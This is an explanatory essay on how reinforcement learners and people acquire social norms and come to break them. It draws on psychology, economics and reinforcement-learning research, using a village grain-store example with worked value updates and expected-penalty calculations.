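# How Agents Learn Social Norms from Experience, and Why They Break Them

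## What a social norm is and how a reinforcement learner works

A social norm is a standard of approved and disapproved behaviour that the members of a group know and enforce informally. For example, norms govern how close strangers stand to each other and how hunters divide a kill. A reinforcement learner is an agent that adjusts its behaviour to obtain more reward over time. The term comes from psychology and computer science, and it applies both to a rat that presses a lever for food and to a program that learns to play a game better from its score. People usually respond to a breach of a norm with something unpleasant, so an agent that learns from unpleasant outcomes can come to obey a norm that nobody has stated to it. It can learn to break the norm by the same process if breaking it brings more reward than obeying it.

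Suppose every household in a village contributes to a shared store of food for the winter, and a norm forbids taking anything from it outside the common distribution. A villager who takes a sack of grain has more food, but if the neighbours notice, they may gossip about him or refuse to help with his roof.

Taking the grain is a violation, which is any behaviour that breaks a norm, whether or not the agent knows the norm. The gossip is a sanction, which is any response by others that penalises a violation, from a frown to a fine. Scholars disagree about whether sanctions belong in the definition of a norm. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Psychology of Normative Cognition* describes norms as group rules that typically appear as regular behaviour, which sanctions and social pressure maintain. *Requirements for an Artificial Agent with Norm Competence* (2019), a paper on what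 a robot would need in order to handle human norms, leaves sanctions out because a community might uphold a norm without ever needing to punish anyone. That is a fair point about the concept, but an agent that learns only from reward and punishment would struggle to learn the norm in such a community, since nothing in its experience would mark taking from the store as wrong.

### What people do and what people approve of

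Psychologists use the word "norm" for two things. A descriptive norm is what people see most members of a group do. An injunctive norm is what its members approve or disapprove of. The two usually agree, which makes them easy to confuse. They differ, for example, in a village where everyone condemns taking from the store but most households quietly do it.

Cialdini, Reno and Kallgren (1990), in *A Focus Theory of Normative Conduct*, tested what happens when what people do conflicts with what they approve of. They watched 139 people return to their cars in a hospital parking garage that had no bins. Each driver found a large handbill under the windscreen wiper. The experimenters had scattered litter on the floor for some drivers and cleaned it for the others. When the garage was littered, 41% of drivers dropped the handbill on the ground, compared with 11% when it was clean. Disapproval of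 littering was presumably the same in both conditions, which differed in the evidence of what other people did.

A littered floor might also encourage littering because one more handbill does little further damage. To separate the explanations, the experimenters had an assistant, posing as a passer-by, drop a handbill in front of some of the drivers. In the littered garage, this raised littering from 32% to 54%. In the clean garage, littering fell from 14% to 6%, even though the drivers had just seen somebody litter without being punished. Cialdini and colleagues think the falling handbill drew attention to how clean everyone else had left the garage.

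Neither that fall nor a similar one in their second experiment was statistically significant on its own. In the second experiment, 18% of visitors to an amusement park littered a clean path, and 10% littered a path with a single handbill on it. FORRT's *Social Norms*, a chapter of an open textbook, describes a 2021 replication by Bergquist and colleagues in which the state of the surroundings again influenced littering, but even one piece of litter could lead people to drop more. The broad effect of other people's behaviour therefore seems well supported, but the effect of one conspicuous violation is still unclear.

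### Expectations about other people

According to the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri (2006), a rule is a social norm in a group when enough members know the rule, know which situations it covers, and prefer to comply only if they hold two expectations. They must expect enough other people to comply, which she calls an empirical expectation, and believe that enough other people expect them to comply, which she calls a normative expectation. For some people, these expectations are enough because they accept that the others' expectation is legitimate. Others comply only if they also believe that the rest may punish or reward them.

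Her account implies that a norm changes what people want, and a small game makes the change visible. Two households each decide whether to take from the store. If both leave it alone, each gets 3. If both take, each gets 1. If only one takes, the taker gets 4 and the other gets 0. A household that cares only about food will take whatever its neighbour does, since 4 is more than 3 and 1 is more than 0. Both households reason this way and end up with 1 each. (Game theorists call this game the prisoner's dilemma.)

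A household that follows the norm ranks the four outcomes differently. It most prefers that both households leave the store alone, then that both take from it, then that it takes while the neighbour refrains, and last that it refrains while the neighbour takes. It therefore wants to do whatever it expects the neighbour to do. In Bicchieri's terms, the norm has transformed a mixed-motive game into a coordination game, and the outcome now depends on what each household expects of the other.

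A norm can therefore exist in a group where hardly anyone is seen following it. Bicchieri's example is the Ik, a starving hunter-gatherer people described by the anthropologist Colin Turnbull. They repaired leaking roofs at night so that nobody could offer help they would have to return, and they hunted alone and in secret to avoid anyone with a claim to a share. They avoided situations where their norms of sharing and repayment would apply, rather than breaking those norms. They would have had little reason to do this if the norms had not existed.

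### States, actions and values

In reinforcement learning terms, the villager at the door of the store is the learner. The state is whatever the learner can tell about its situation, such as that it is hungry, the store is full and nobody is about. The actions are the things it can do, such as take a sack or leave the store alone. The reward is the quantity the learner tries to maximise, and punishment is negative reward. The policy is the probability that the learner chooses each action in each state. The value of an action in a state, written Q, is the total future reward the learner expects from taking that action.

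At first the learner does not know these values and has to estimate them from experience. For a choice with no later consequences, one rule is enough:

Q ← Q + α(r − Q)

Here r is the reward that has just arrived and α, the learning rate, is a number between 0 and 1. The difference r − Q is the prediction error, the gap between what the learner got and what it expected. The learner moves its estimate part of the way towards the new result, and α fixes how large a part. Suppose that a villager's value for taking a sack stands at 2 and his learning rate is 0.25. The grain is worth 4 to him, but this time the neighbours catch him, and their anger costs him 10. The reward is 4 − 10 = −6, so:

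Q ← 2 + 0.25 × (−6 − 2) = 0

If leaving the store alone has a value of 1, he preferred taking before the sanction and prefers leaving afterwards. An unnoticed theft would raise the value of taking again by the same calculation. Over many repetitions, Q hovers around the average reward, with recent outcomes counting most. Nobody has told him a rule, and philosophers dispute whether an agent that holds back because taking has a lower learned value is following the norm.

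When an action has later consequences, the learner replaces r with a quantity that includes estimated future reward. A common choice is r + γ max Q(s′, a′), where s′ is the state the action leads to, the maximum is over the actions a′ available there, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes distant reward count for less. A villager whose theft loses him his neighbours' help for a whole winter needs this longer form, because most of the loss comes weeks after the theft.

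This kind of learner gets evidence about an action only by trying it, so it usually picks the action with the highest value but occasionally tries another. Having to try actions makes prohibitions hard to learn. Bicchieri points out that people rarely see prohibited behaviour, and that newcomers to a country learn many unwritten prohibitions, such as not staring at passers-by, only by trial and error. A learner that meets a harsh sanction early on may also avoid the store for good and never discover that the neighbours have stopped watching it.

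### Planning and habit

The update rule keeps only a running average of past reward. A villager who uses it chooses by that average, without predicting what will happen if he opens the door. This is habit, also called "model-free" choice. Planning, or "model-based" choice, means predicting the consequences of each action and judging them by their current value. Suppose the whole village leaves for a wedding. A planner works out at once that nobody will see him take the grain. A villager who acts from habit gives taking the same low value as he did yesterday, so he leaves the store alone until new experience changes that value.

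Psychologists distinguish planning from habit in animals by changing the value of a reward after training. A hungry rat learns to press a lever for food pellets. The experimenter then lets it eat until it no longer wants food, and returns it to the lever. A rat that plans will foresee a pellet it does not want and press less, so a rat that presses as before appears to act from habit. The lever delivers no food during the test, because otherwise the rat could learn on the spot that pressing now brings something it does not want, and its behaviour would no longer show how it had been choosing.

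A rat that keeps pressing a lever for food it no longer wants may have a habit, or it may be planning with an outdated idea of what the food is worth. Such experiments are usually taken to show that long practice turns planning into habit, but the results in Dickinson, Balleine and colleagues (1995), *Motivational control after extended instrumental training*, also fit the second explanation. Rats that were no longer hungry kept pressing unless they had previously eaten the pellets when not hungry. Perhaps the rats that kept pressing foresaw the pellet but had never learned that it is less appealing on a full stomach. Among rats that had learned this, the reduction in pressing disappeared after longer training, as one would expect if a habit had formed. But a second experiment traced the persistence to how often the rats had eaten the pellets while hungry, not to the extra practice at the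 lever. In a third, the experimenters gave heavily trained rats more experience of the pellets without hunger, and the reduction came back.

People seem to keep norms in both ways. Bicchieri distinguishes a deliberational route, in which a person consciously weighs consequences, from a heuristic route, in which cues in the situation call up a default rule. She thinks people often follow even important norms, such as those of fair exchange, without much thought, but deliberate when they feel tempted to shirk or will have to answer for the choice. The parallel with habit is loose, because her default rules are not averages of past reward. Some people also come to value compliance for itself, which psychologists call internalisation.

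### Four reasons for taking from the store

A villager who takes a sack of grain from the store may never have learned the norm against it. If he has just arrived from a place where everyone helps themselves, he has not been sanctioned for taking grain or seen anyone disapprove of it, so the value he puts on taking it reflects only the grain.

He may instead know the norm but have misjudged whether it applied. Norms apply to particular kinds of situation. In Bicchieri's examples, a duty of revenge lapses when the death was a proven accident, and a duty to repay a gift may lapse when the gift was a bribe. *Requirements for an Artificial Agent with Norm Competence* reports preliminary research in which people named the norms for everyday scenes such as a boardroom or a jogging path, and 95% of those norms were specific to the scene. A person has to recognise the scene from the place, the hour,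 the occasion and the roles of those present, and can make a mistake. A villager who wrongly believes that the winter distribution began this morning takes his sack in good faith. In reinforcement learning terms, he has used the value that belongs to a different state.

Another villager has learned that breaking the norm benefits him. He has taken grain several times without anyone noticing, and each success has raised the value he assigns to taking it, until that value exceeded the value he assigns to leaving the store alone. He may know that his neighbours would disapprove. Bicchieri expects some opportunism of this kind wherever a norm conflicts with self-interest.

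The remaining possibility is an override, in which an agent that has learned the norm breaks it because something else matters more. For example, the villager might steal from the store because his children have not eaten for three days. He still thinks stealing is as wrong, or as bad for him, as he did last month, but their hunger outweighs that. Once the family has food, he stops stealing, whereas a man who has learned that theft benefits him may continue even when he has plenty to eat.

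A villager who always kept the norm sees his neighbours emptying the store and joins in. This case doesn't fit neatly with the others, because nothing outweighed the norm for him. On Bicchieri's account, he preferred to comply only if he expected others to, and he no longer expects that. He most resembles the villager who has learned that breaking the norm is rewarding, except that he learned it by watching others.

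In each of these cases, an onlooker sees only a man with a sack. Compliance is just as hard to interpret, because someone who walks past the store may be following the norm or may simply have enough to eat. *Requirements for an Artificial Agent with Norm Competence* makes the same point with a beach on a hot day, where many people eat ice cream and many stand in line for it, but only standing in line reflects a norm. People may also praise a rule in public and break it in private. Bicchieri concludes that behaviour has to be interpreted together with what people believe and expect.

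We can learn more by changing the circumstances one at a time, as with the rat. The newcomer should stop once someone explains the rule to him. The villager who mistook the date of the distribution should put the sack back once someone corrects him. A guard at the door should stop the man who has learned that theft is rewarding, immediately if he plans and after a few sanctions if he acts from habit. Giving food to the man who was overriding the norm should stop him, even when nobody is on watch. These tests can mislead, because a guard may also deter a hungry man, and a full stomach makes theft less attractive to an opportunist.

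A further difficulty with the override is that a learner can show it even when nothing in the learner corresponds to the norm except the rewards it expects. If hunger is part of the learner's state, it stores separate values for taking when hungry and taking when fed, and plain averaging can make the first high and the second low. The learner will then steal when hungry and refrain when fed, just as a person who weighs a norm against need would.

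## Where a learned norm sits in the decision process

A villager who steals when hungry and refrains when fed may be weighing a norm against his need, or he may only have stored a separate value for stealing in each condition. To tell which, an observer would have to know what the norm had changed in his decision process. *A Common Framework for Theories of Norm Compliance* (Morris and Cushman, 2018) sorts the main explanations of why people obey norms by which part of that process the norm changes. It uses reinforcement learning because this separates several things that a word like "motivation" covers.

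A decision in their framework involves five variables: the state as the learner represents it, the available actions, the predicted consequences, the reward (R) and the stored values (Q). The predicted consequences are the learner's beliefs about where each action leads, written T(s′ | s, a) for the probability that action a in state s produces state s′. A learner that plans works out the value of an action from its predictions and rewards:

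value of a in s = Σ T(s′ | s, a) × [R(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)]

The sum runs over the states that the action might lead to. V(s′) is the value of the best action available in s′, and γ again makes later rewards count for less. A learner that acts from habit skips this calculation and looks up Q.

A norm against taking from the store could change any of the five. The villager might come to see the sacks as the village's winter food rather than just grain. Taking a sack might never occur to him. He might expect his neighbours' anger, find theft unpleasant in itself, or have a low stored value for taking. Each of these changes except the first could explain his compliance on its own.

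### Fear of consequences

On the planning account, the norm changes only what the villager predicts. He would want grain and dislike being shunned even in a village without the norm, but here he has learned that taking grain will get him shunned. He can learn this from his own punishment, from watching someone else's, or from a neighbour's warning. Morris and Cushman suggest that more kinds of experience can change a prediction than can change a reward or a stored value.

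This kind of compliance is also easy to lose. The villager will steal whenever he predicts that the grain's value outweighs the likely sanction, for instance when he is alone or about to leave the village for good. Credible news that nobody will punish him is enough to make him stop complying.

Economic games provide the usual evidence against this account. In a dictator game, one player decides how to split a sum of money with a stranger, who must accept the split. In an ultimatum game, the stranger can reject the offer, leaving both with nothing. In a public goods game, each member of a group can put money into a common pot, which the experimenter enlarges and shares out equally. Everyone gains if all contribute, but each player gains more by keeping their own money. When the players are anonymous and meet only once, a selfish planner should give nothing in the dictator game and contribute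 nothing to the pot, yet many people give and contribute.

Players may not believe that they are anonymous or that they will never meet again. Delton and colleagues (2011), whom Morris and Cushman cite, simulated the evolution of agents that could not be certain whether they would meet a partner again. Generosity evolved even towards partners who seemed unlikely to return, because a wasted gift is a small loss compared with missing a long series of exchanges. In *Rethinking Norm Psychology*, the psychologist Heyes (2023) similarly suggests that players who pay to punish others may want to impress the experimenter, who is always watching.

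Participants might also misunderstand the game. Andreoni (1995), in *Cooperation in Public-Goods Experiments*, tried to separate confusion from kindness and attributed about half of all cooperation to people who understood that they would earn more by keeping their money. So the games are good evidence against a selfish planner who understands the rules and believes the instructions, but weaker evidence against one who doubts the instructions.

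### Stored values

On the habit account, the villager leaves the store alone because taking from it has gone badly or leaving it alone has gone well. This takes repeated experience, and a single warning would do little. Heyes gives the example of Victorian children who learned to stand when an adult entered the room. At first they stood to earn smiles and avoid scoldings, but after enough repetition they stood automatically. Heyes thinks they would have found it hard to stop even if someone had told them to.

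A villager with such a habit leaves the grain store alone even when the other villagers are away at the wedding. He may still break the norm somewhere unfamiliar, such as a neighbouring village whose store looks nothing like his own, because the value he learned is attached to a different state. To lose the habit, he would have to take grain several times without being punished, or repeatedly leave it alone and get no reward.

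People may be generous in anonymous games out of habit. Sharing usually benefits the sharer in ordinary life, where people meet again and talk about each other, and players bring the values they learned there into the laboratory. If so, people who have no time to think should be more cooperative. Rand, Greene and Nowak (2012), in *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed*, reported that participants who had to decide quickly contributed more to a common pot than those who had to wait.

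Morris and Cushman cite this result, among others, as support for the habit account, but they note that the evidence on generosity is mixed. They also point out that a proper test would vary the norm as well as the time limit, and show that haste matters only when the norm is present. Few experiments had done this, and without it, haste might just be making people kinder rather than more likely to follow a norm.

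Replications have since weakened the evidence further. *Registered Replication Report* (Bouwmeester, Verkoeijen and colleagues, 2017) combined 21 preregistered repeats of one of the original experiments. Across all participants, those told to hurry contributed 0.37 percentage points less than those told to wait, whereas in the original data they had contributed 8.6 points more. About two thirds of this group missed the deadline. When the analysis included only participants who kept to the time limits, as the original analysis had, those told to hurry contributed about 10 points more. But people who manage to answer quickly may differ from those who don't, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of time pressure.

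*The Intuitive Cooperation Hypothesis Revisited* (Kvarven, Strømland and colleagues, 2020) pooled 82 experiments that used time pressure, distraction, mental fatigue or instructions to rely on feeling. Intuition had a small positive effect on cooperation, but the effect depended entirely on six experiments that encouraged participants to follow their emotions. The time-pressure experiments therefore give little support to the idea that habit produces cooperation. Even a reliable effect would have been ambiguous, because someone who enjoys sharing, or who never thinks of keeping everything, might also decide quickly.

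### Why people go on complying

A habit learned outside the laboratory should fade inside it if it is no longer rewarded. Suppose that, after years of thanks and returned favours, a woman values contributing to a common pot at 5 and keeping her money at 3. In the anonymous game, contributing brings her 2 and keeping brings 4. With a learning rate of 0.25, her value for contributing falls to 4.25 after one round, then 3.69, 3.27 and 2.95. After four rounds it is below her value for keeping, so she should start keeping her money.

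Contributions usually fall when people play repeatedly, but they rarely disappear. Morris and Cushman treat cooperation in one-shot games as evidence against pure planning, and the persistence of contributions in repeated games as evidence against pure habit. A player with long experience of anonymous games has had many chances to learn that cooperation in them goes unrewarded.

How much this proves depends on how fast people learn. With a learning rate of 0.01, the same woman would need 110 rounds before she preferred to keep her money, and few experiments last that long. The fall in contributions is also ambiguous. It might show a habit fading, but Bicchieri's account predicts it too, because people who comply only if they expect others to comply will stop when they see others keeping their money.

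If the woman values contributing in itself, a slow learning rate isn't needed to explain her persistence. Suppose contributing gives her satisfaction worth 3 on top of the 2 in money. Her total reward is then 5, which is what she expected, so there is no prediction error and the value she assigns to contributing doesn't change. Keeping her money would still bring only 4.

### Internalisation

This is internalisation, a change in what the agent finds rewarding. The villager who has internalised the norm dislikes taking from the store even when he is certain that nobody will find out. Economists have described several rewards that might lie behind such behaviour. In a model by Fehr and Schmidt (1999), which Morris and Cushman cite, people dislike unequal outcomes. For a player who has more than the other, the utility is:

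U = own money − β × (own money − other's money)

Here β measures how much the player dislikes being ahead. In a dictator game with 10 coins, each coin the player gives away costs her 1 and narrows the gap by 2. She gives until the shares are equal if β is more than ½, and gives nothing if it is less. If only a third of each coin reached the other player, giving one would narrow the gap by 4/3, and she would give only if β were more than ¾. If a norm works through reward in this way, people should comply less when they have to give up more for the same effect.

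Disliking inequality differs from disliking breaking a norm. In *What You Don't Know Won't Hurt Me*, Dana, Cain and Dawes (2006) let players in a 10-dollar dictator game leave with 9 dollars, in which case the other person would get nothing and never learn of the game. About a third left. A player who cared only about money and equality would never do this, since by staying she could have kept all 10 dollars, or kept 9 and given 1 away. When the receiver would never know about the game anyway, almost nobody gave up a dollar to leave. Many players seem to have wanted to avoid disappointing someone's expectation. The Ik similarly mended their roofs at night so that the norm of repayment would not arise.

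How an agent acquires such a reward is less clear than how it learns a prediction. Heyes proposes that the agent acquires it through ordinary conditioning. When the Victorian child stands up, she feels her own movement and then receives attention and smiles. After enough pairings, the feeling of standing up in that setting becomes pleasant in itself. But a pleasure acquired this way normally fades once the original reward stops following it. Unless something else renews the pleasure, Heyes's mechanism may explain compliance that lasts a long time without reward better than compliance that lasts indefinitely.

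Another possibility is that people treat praise as information about what is good. *Social Is Special* (Ho, MacGlashan and colleagues, 2017) argues that people use praise and blame to communicate, and that a learner should interpret them as messages as well as experience them as pleasant or unpleasant. A child who takes a scolding as a message might change her view of the act, whereas one who only finds it painful learns to avoid being scolded.

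In *How we learn social norms*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2023) describe internalisation as the last of three stages. A newcomer to a city first watches other people and guesses what they expect, then adjusts the guess according to their smiles and frowns, and finally absorbs the norm. In their account, the newcomer may absorb it as a personal value, as something the majority does, or as a default option. Only the personal value clearly involves a change in reward. A newcomer who follows the majority may stop when the majority changes, and one who follows a default may only have a habit. Continued obedience in private is therefore weak evidence that someone values a norm for itself.

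This account makes an override easiest to describe. The villager finds theft unpleasant, but his children's hunger is worse, so he takes the grain while still disliking the theft. The norm still affects him when he is anonymous, because the penalty is his own dislike of stealing. News about the neighbours should not remove that dislike either. He would need experiences that change how theft feels, and Morris and Cushman think fewer kinds of experience can do this than can change a prediction.

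### Rewards that nothing can outweigh

If the norm is a reward, a large enough competing reward should outweigh it, but people often say that no sum of money would justify selling a child or letting a patient die. Psychologists call such exchanges taboo trade-offs. In *The Psychology of the Unthinkable*, Tetlock and colleagues (2000) had participants read about a hospital administrator who could spend a million dollars either on saving a sick boy or on the hospital's other needs. Participants thought worse of him when he took a long time to decide, even if he then chose the boy. But when he had to choose between two boys, they respected him more for deliberating.

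Philosophers have described norms that work this way. Joseph Raz called a reason "exclusionary" if it is a reason not to act on certain other reasons. A promise to a friend, for example, can exclude the pleasure of staying at home as a reason, rather than outweigh it. Robert Nozick similarly treated rights as limits on what a person may do in pursuit of a goal, not as goals to be traded against one another.

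Making the reward for compliance very large does not solve the problem. If the villager's dislike of theft is worth −1,000, then grain worth 1,001 outweighs it. If the dislike is infinite, even a tiny chance of theft outweighs every other consideration. A villager who thought there was a one-in-a-million chance that he would give in to temptation when he passed the store would have to avoid that street forever, however much he needed to use it, and people with strict norms do not behave this way.

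One reply is that people make these trade-offs all the time but prefer not to say so. Every hospital has a limited budget, so its administrators put some price on lengthening a life, even if they never state it. Ubel's *Pricing Life* (2001), which Morris and Cushman cite on this point, argues for rationing health care openly. There is also some support from an experiment with games. Andreoni and Miller's *Giving According to GARP* (2002) varied how much it cost participants to give money away and found that most chose as though they were balancing generosity against its price.

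This reply explains people's choices better than their anger at the administrator who paused to think. That anger could itself be a sanction. If neighbours condemn anyone who openly considers stealing, the villager has good reason to hide that he would steal for a large enough gain, or to avoid working out how large it would have to be.

### Actions that never come to mind

In Morris and Cushman's fourth account of compliance, the norm limits which actions a person considers. The villager walks past the store without thinking of taking a sack. He never weighs the grain against anything, so the norm can be strict without an infinite reward.

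People have to ignore most of the things they could do, or they would never finish deciding. *How we know what not to think* (Phillips, Morris and Cushman, 2019) reviews research on how they do this and concludes that the actions people consider by default are both likely and generally valuable. Forbidden actions are often neither, since few people take them and those who do often regret it. Consistent with this, an experiment in *Morality Constrains the Default Representation of What Is Possible* (Phillips and Cushman, 2017) found that participants who had to answer quickly were more inclined to call immoral events impossible than participants who had time to reflect.

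Ordinary experience may therefore be enough to remove an option from consideration. The villager never sees anyone take from the store, or he stops thinking about taking because it went badly before. *Bonsai Trees in Your Head* (Huys et al., 2012) found a similar pattern in a planning task without any norms. Participants tended to stop exploring a sequence of moves once it led to a large loss, even when later moves would have more than made up for it. A villager who stops at the thought of his neighbours' anger might likewise never consider how much grain his family would have afterwards.

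Other people may also encourage the villager not to think about stealing. *Uncalculating Cooperation Is Used to Signal Trustworthiness* (Jordan et al., 2016) found that people trusted partners more if they agreed to help without first checking the cost. Someone who checks first might refuse when the cost is high. Similarly, a villager who is never seen considering theft is safer to leave near the store, and his neighbours may reward him for it.

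This kind of compliance can persist despite anonymity and large temptations, but a suggestion may be enough to end it. Suppose a friend says, "We could just take some," and the villager considers stealing for the first time. He may still refuse if he has learned to fear the consequences or to find theft repulsive, but if he was honest only because stealing hadn't occurred to him, he will take the grain. A notice forbidding theft might also give him the idea, or he might think of it himself if hunger makes him search harder for ways to feed his family.

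The evidence that norms affect what people consider is more direct than the evidence that this effect explains their behaviour outside the laboratory. A person who, under time pressure, calls an immoral event in a story impossible may still think of stealing when an opportunity arises. Morris and Cushman also say that nobody yet knows how many kinds of experience can change the set of actions a person considers.

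### Whether humans inherit a psychology for norms

All four accounts can be built from learning abilities that people also use for other things. Some researchers on human evolution think these accounts leave out an inherited capacity for norms. Heyes treats a model by the philosophers Chandra Sripada and Stephen Stich as the clearest statement of this view. The model has two innate mechanisms. One detects signs of a norm in other people's behaviour and infers what the norm requires. The other stores the rule and produces a motive to obey it for its own sake, along with a motive to punish people who break it. In reinforcement learning terms, a child with these mechanisms could go directly from noticing a rule to finding compliance rewarding, without a history of smiles and scoldings.

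Sripada and Stich pointed to four facts about norms. Every known society has them, they matter greatly to people's lives, children follow them early without being taught to, and people obey them even when they have nothing to gain. Heyes accepts all four but denies that they show an innate mechanism. She points out that reading is important too, yet writing is too recent for humans to have evolved a mechanism for it. Societies that face similar problems of cooperation could have arrived at norms independently, especially since their norms differ so much and some enforce them far more strictly than others.

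When an ability appears early in development, Heyes asks how much a child could have learned by that age. Three-year-olds who have seen an adult use an object in a particular way will protest when a puppet uses it differently, saying things like "No, it does not go like this!" By that age, children have often been rewarded for copying adults and have heard adults comment on other people's conduct, so they could have learned this apparent rule enforcement from experience. An innate mechanism would be the better explanation only if children showed the ability before they had enough information to learn it.

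She also cites evidence that people separate norms from other regularities less than the innate model suggests. In one experiment, children aged 4 to 13 heard that members of a group commonly listened to a certain kind of music, and disapproved of a member who listened to something else. In another, adults learned about a fictional hunting tool called a "stagnar". Their idea of a normal stagnar blended the lengths they had seen most often with the lengths they had been told were good for hunting. A mechanism that responded only to approval and disapproval should have ignored how common each length was. But people may have good reason to combine the two, since what most members of a group do is usually a clue to what they approve of.

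Brain studies make it plausible that agreement is rewarding. When people rate faces or music and then learn that others agree with them, brain areas that also respond to food and money become active. Disagreement activates areas involved in processing punishment. These findings do not settle how people detect a norm, because an innate detector could also send its results to the brain's general reward system.

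The evidence that people are motivated to punish is weaker outside the laboratory than in the games. Heyes cites naturalistic experiments in Western populations in which people rarely gave anything up to punish someone who had wronged a third person when nobody was watching. In small-scale societies, people seldom do so unless they or their relatives have suffered serious harm. She thinks much early enforcement is simpler than punishment. People find familiar behaviour comfortable and unfamiliar behaviour unsettling, so they are friendlier towards those who act as expected, without intending to teach them anything. If she is right, a learner may meet with hostility merely for being unusual and be unable to tell from the hostility alone whether it has broken a norm.

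Heyes argues that general-purpose learning gets compliance and enforcement started in early childhood, but she does not claim that it explains everything about norms. In her account, children later acquire a distinctively human ability to reason about what is allowed, required or forbidden, which they learn from other people much as they learn to read. Her opponents agree that people learn the content of norms from others, but disagree with her about whether people learn or inherit the ability to think about norms. Her evidence makes a general-purpose learner a credible starting point, though it does not rule out inherited biases that make some norms easier to learn. Westra and Andrews, in *A pluralistic framework for the psychology of norms*, reject the search for a single system behind norm following.

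### Recognising the situation and choosing what to do

A learner with good values can still choose the wrong action if it misreads the situation. In *Two Neurocomputational Building Blocks of Social Norm Compliance*, the philosopher Colombo (2013) describes two kinds of system. A Bayesian system represents the social situation, revising the probability of each possibility as evidence arrives. A reinforcement learning system uses that representation to choose an action. Colombo's account adds detail about the state, the one variable in Morris and Cushman's framework that the four accounts of compliance don't address.

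Consider the villager who wonders whether the winter distribution has begun. He thinks there is a 20% chance that it has. Then he sees two neighbours carrying sacks away from the store, a sight he considers 90% likely during the distribution and 10% likely at any other time. Bayes' rule gives the new probability:

(0.2 × 0.9) ÷ (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1) ≈ 0.69

Suppose taking a sack is worth 4 to him during the distribution and −6 outside it, and leaving the grain alone is worth 0. Before he saw the neighbours, taking a sack had an expected value of 0.2 × 4 + 0.8 × (−6) = −4. Its expected value is now about 0.9, which is more than 0, so he takes one. If the neighbours were thieves, he has broken the norm even though neither what he wants nor the values he has learned have changed.

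Real situations are harder to interpret than this one. Colombo notes that North Americans tip in restaurants and taxis but not in shoe shops, and that excellent service prompts a larger tip in North America but generally not in Japan. People can also differ in how confident they are that a norm applies, and in how attached they are to it when it does. Sometimes two norms conflict, and a person cannot avoid disappointing somebody.

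In principle, a person trying to work out what others expect would have to consider what they think he expects, what they think he thinks they expect, and so on without end. Colombo suggests that people keep this manageable in two ways. They stop early, after about one and a half steps on average, according to research on strategic games. They also learn with experience to rely on outward cues, such as dress, tone of voice or the layout of a room, from which they can recognize what others expect without reasoning about other minds.

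Colombo's proposal involves three kinds of prediction error. A sensory error is a mismatch between what the learner perceives and what it expected to perceive, and it corrects the learner's picture of the situation. A reward error is the familiar r − Q, which corrects stored values. A state error arises when an action leads somewhere unexpected, and it corrects the predictions used in planning. If the villager takes a sack and his neighbours laugh instead of getting angry, he may have to revise his reading of the occasion, raise his stored value for taking grain, and change his prediction of how people will react.

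People also make themselves predictable to one another by complying with norms, and Colombo thinks norms serve partly to reduce this uncertainty. He presents the proposal as a hypothesis about the brain, and acknowledges that researchers still dispute whether brains carry out Bayesian inference or reinforcement learning in the way he describes. He also accepts that if people learn norms with the same systems they use to learn other regularities, they can learn to comply with irrational or immoral norms, because nothing in those systems guarantees that the norms are good.

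## How reward and punishment can teach an agent to break a norm

A villager can know exactly what his neighbours disapprove of and still learn to do it. Whether he does depends on what he gets from breaking the norm, how often and how soon he is punished, and whose experiences he learns from.

### When breaking a norm pays

Suppose that a stolen sack of grain is worth b to the villager, that his neighbours catch him with probability p, and that their sanction costs him s. If leaving the store alone is worth 0, a theft brings him b − ps on average. With enough experience, his value for taking settles around that average, so he learns to steal if

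b > p × s

If b is 1 and s is 10, the average reward for stealing is positive whenever p is below 0.1. If the neighbours catch one theft in 20, his average reward per theft is 0.5, and he learns to steal. If they catch one in five, the average falls to −1, and he learns to leave the grain alone.

Economists apply the same reasoning to crime. In *Crime and Punishment*, Becker (1974) assumed that a person commits an offence if its expected utility exceeds that of spending the same time and resources on something else. On this view, offenders have the same basic motives as everyone else but face different benefits and costs. Hunger, for example, raises the benefit of stealing food.

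The condition assumes that the villager weighs gains and losses in proportion to their size, that p and s stay constant, and that he has stolen often enough to know the average. It also assumes that he loses nothing by obeying. *ROSARL* (2023), a paper on the smallest penalty that keeps a learner out of forbidden states, gives an example where obeying does bring losses. The learner can get stuck in a state where it loses some reward at every step. If the penalty for entering the forbidden state is only 1, the best policy is to enter it and escape these repeated losses. The learner stays out only if the penalty exceeds 2.

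Even a large penalty for every violation may not produce full compliance. Scheutz and Little, in *Using Simple Deontic Constraints for Fast Norm-Conforming Reinforcement Learning*, trained a simulated supermarket shopper to fetch a basket. It gained 1,000 for reaching the baskets, lost 1 for each of the other time steps, and lost 50 for each violation, such as bumping into another shopper or blocking the exit. They report that such a learner breaks norms during training and continues to break some afterwards. Some of these violations may have increased the total reward despite the penalty, while others may have occurred because training was incomplete.

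### Rare sanctions

In the condition above, only the product of p and s matters. A village could therefore watch its store half as often, double the sanction, and deter theft just as well with less effort. Becker drew this conclusion for offenders who neither like nor dislike risk. He also noted that people with judicial experience commonly believe that raising the probability of punishment deters more than raising its severity. In his model, this can be true only if offenders like risk. Learning from experience provides another explanation for why probability could matter more than severity.

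Compare two villages where a theft is worth 1. In the first, p is 0.05 and s is 30. In the second, p is 0.5 and s is 3. The expected penalty is 1.5 in both, so theft loses 0.5 on average and nobody should learn to steal. But the chance of stealing ten times without a sanction is very different:

- Rare and severe: 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60
- Frequent and mild: 0.5¹⁰ ≈ 0.001

About 60% of villagers who steal ten times in the first village are never punished, compared with 0.1% in the second. If one of these unpunished villagers starts with a value of 0 for taking and has a learning rate of 0.1, the ten thefts raise that value to 0.65. He has learned correctly from his experience, but it didn't include punishment, the one outcome that makes theft a bad idea.

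If he keeps stealing, his neighbours will probably catch him eventually. On average, they first sanction him at his 20th theft in the first village and at his second in the other. If a learner responds strongly to a severe sanction, making sanctions rare may only delay when it learns to stop stealing, although the village loses a lot of grain in the meantime.

People seem to give rare outcomes too little weight even when they can gather as much experience as they like. In *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice*, Hertwig, Barron and colleagues offered students a choice between losing 3 points for certain and a 10% chance of losing 32. Of the students who were told the odds, 64% chose the certain loss, compared with 28% of those who had to learn the odds by pressing buttons and watching the outcomes. Across all six choices, 78% of those who learned by sampling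 saw the rare outcome less often than its probability implied, because they typically stopped after about 15 draws.

Researchers still disagree about why people behave this way. *On the descriptive value of the reliance on small-samples assumption* (Erev, Cohen and Yakobi, 2022) describes two explanations that different studies have favoured. One is that people rely on small samples of their experience, and the other is that a significant minority are strongly short-sighted.

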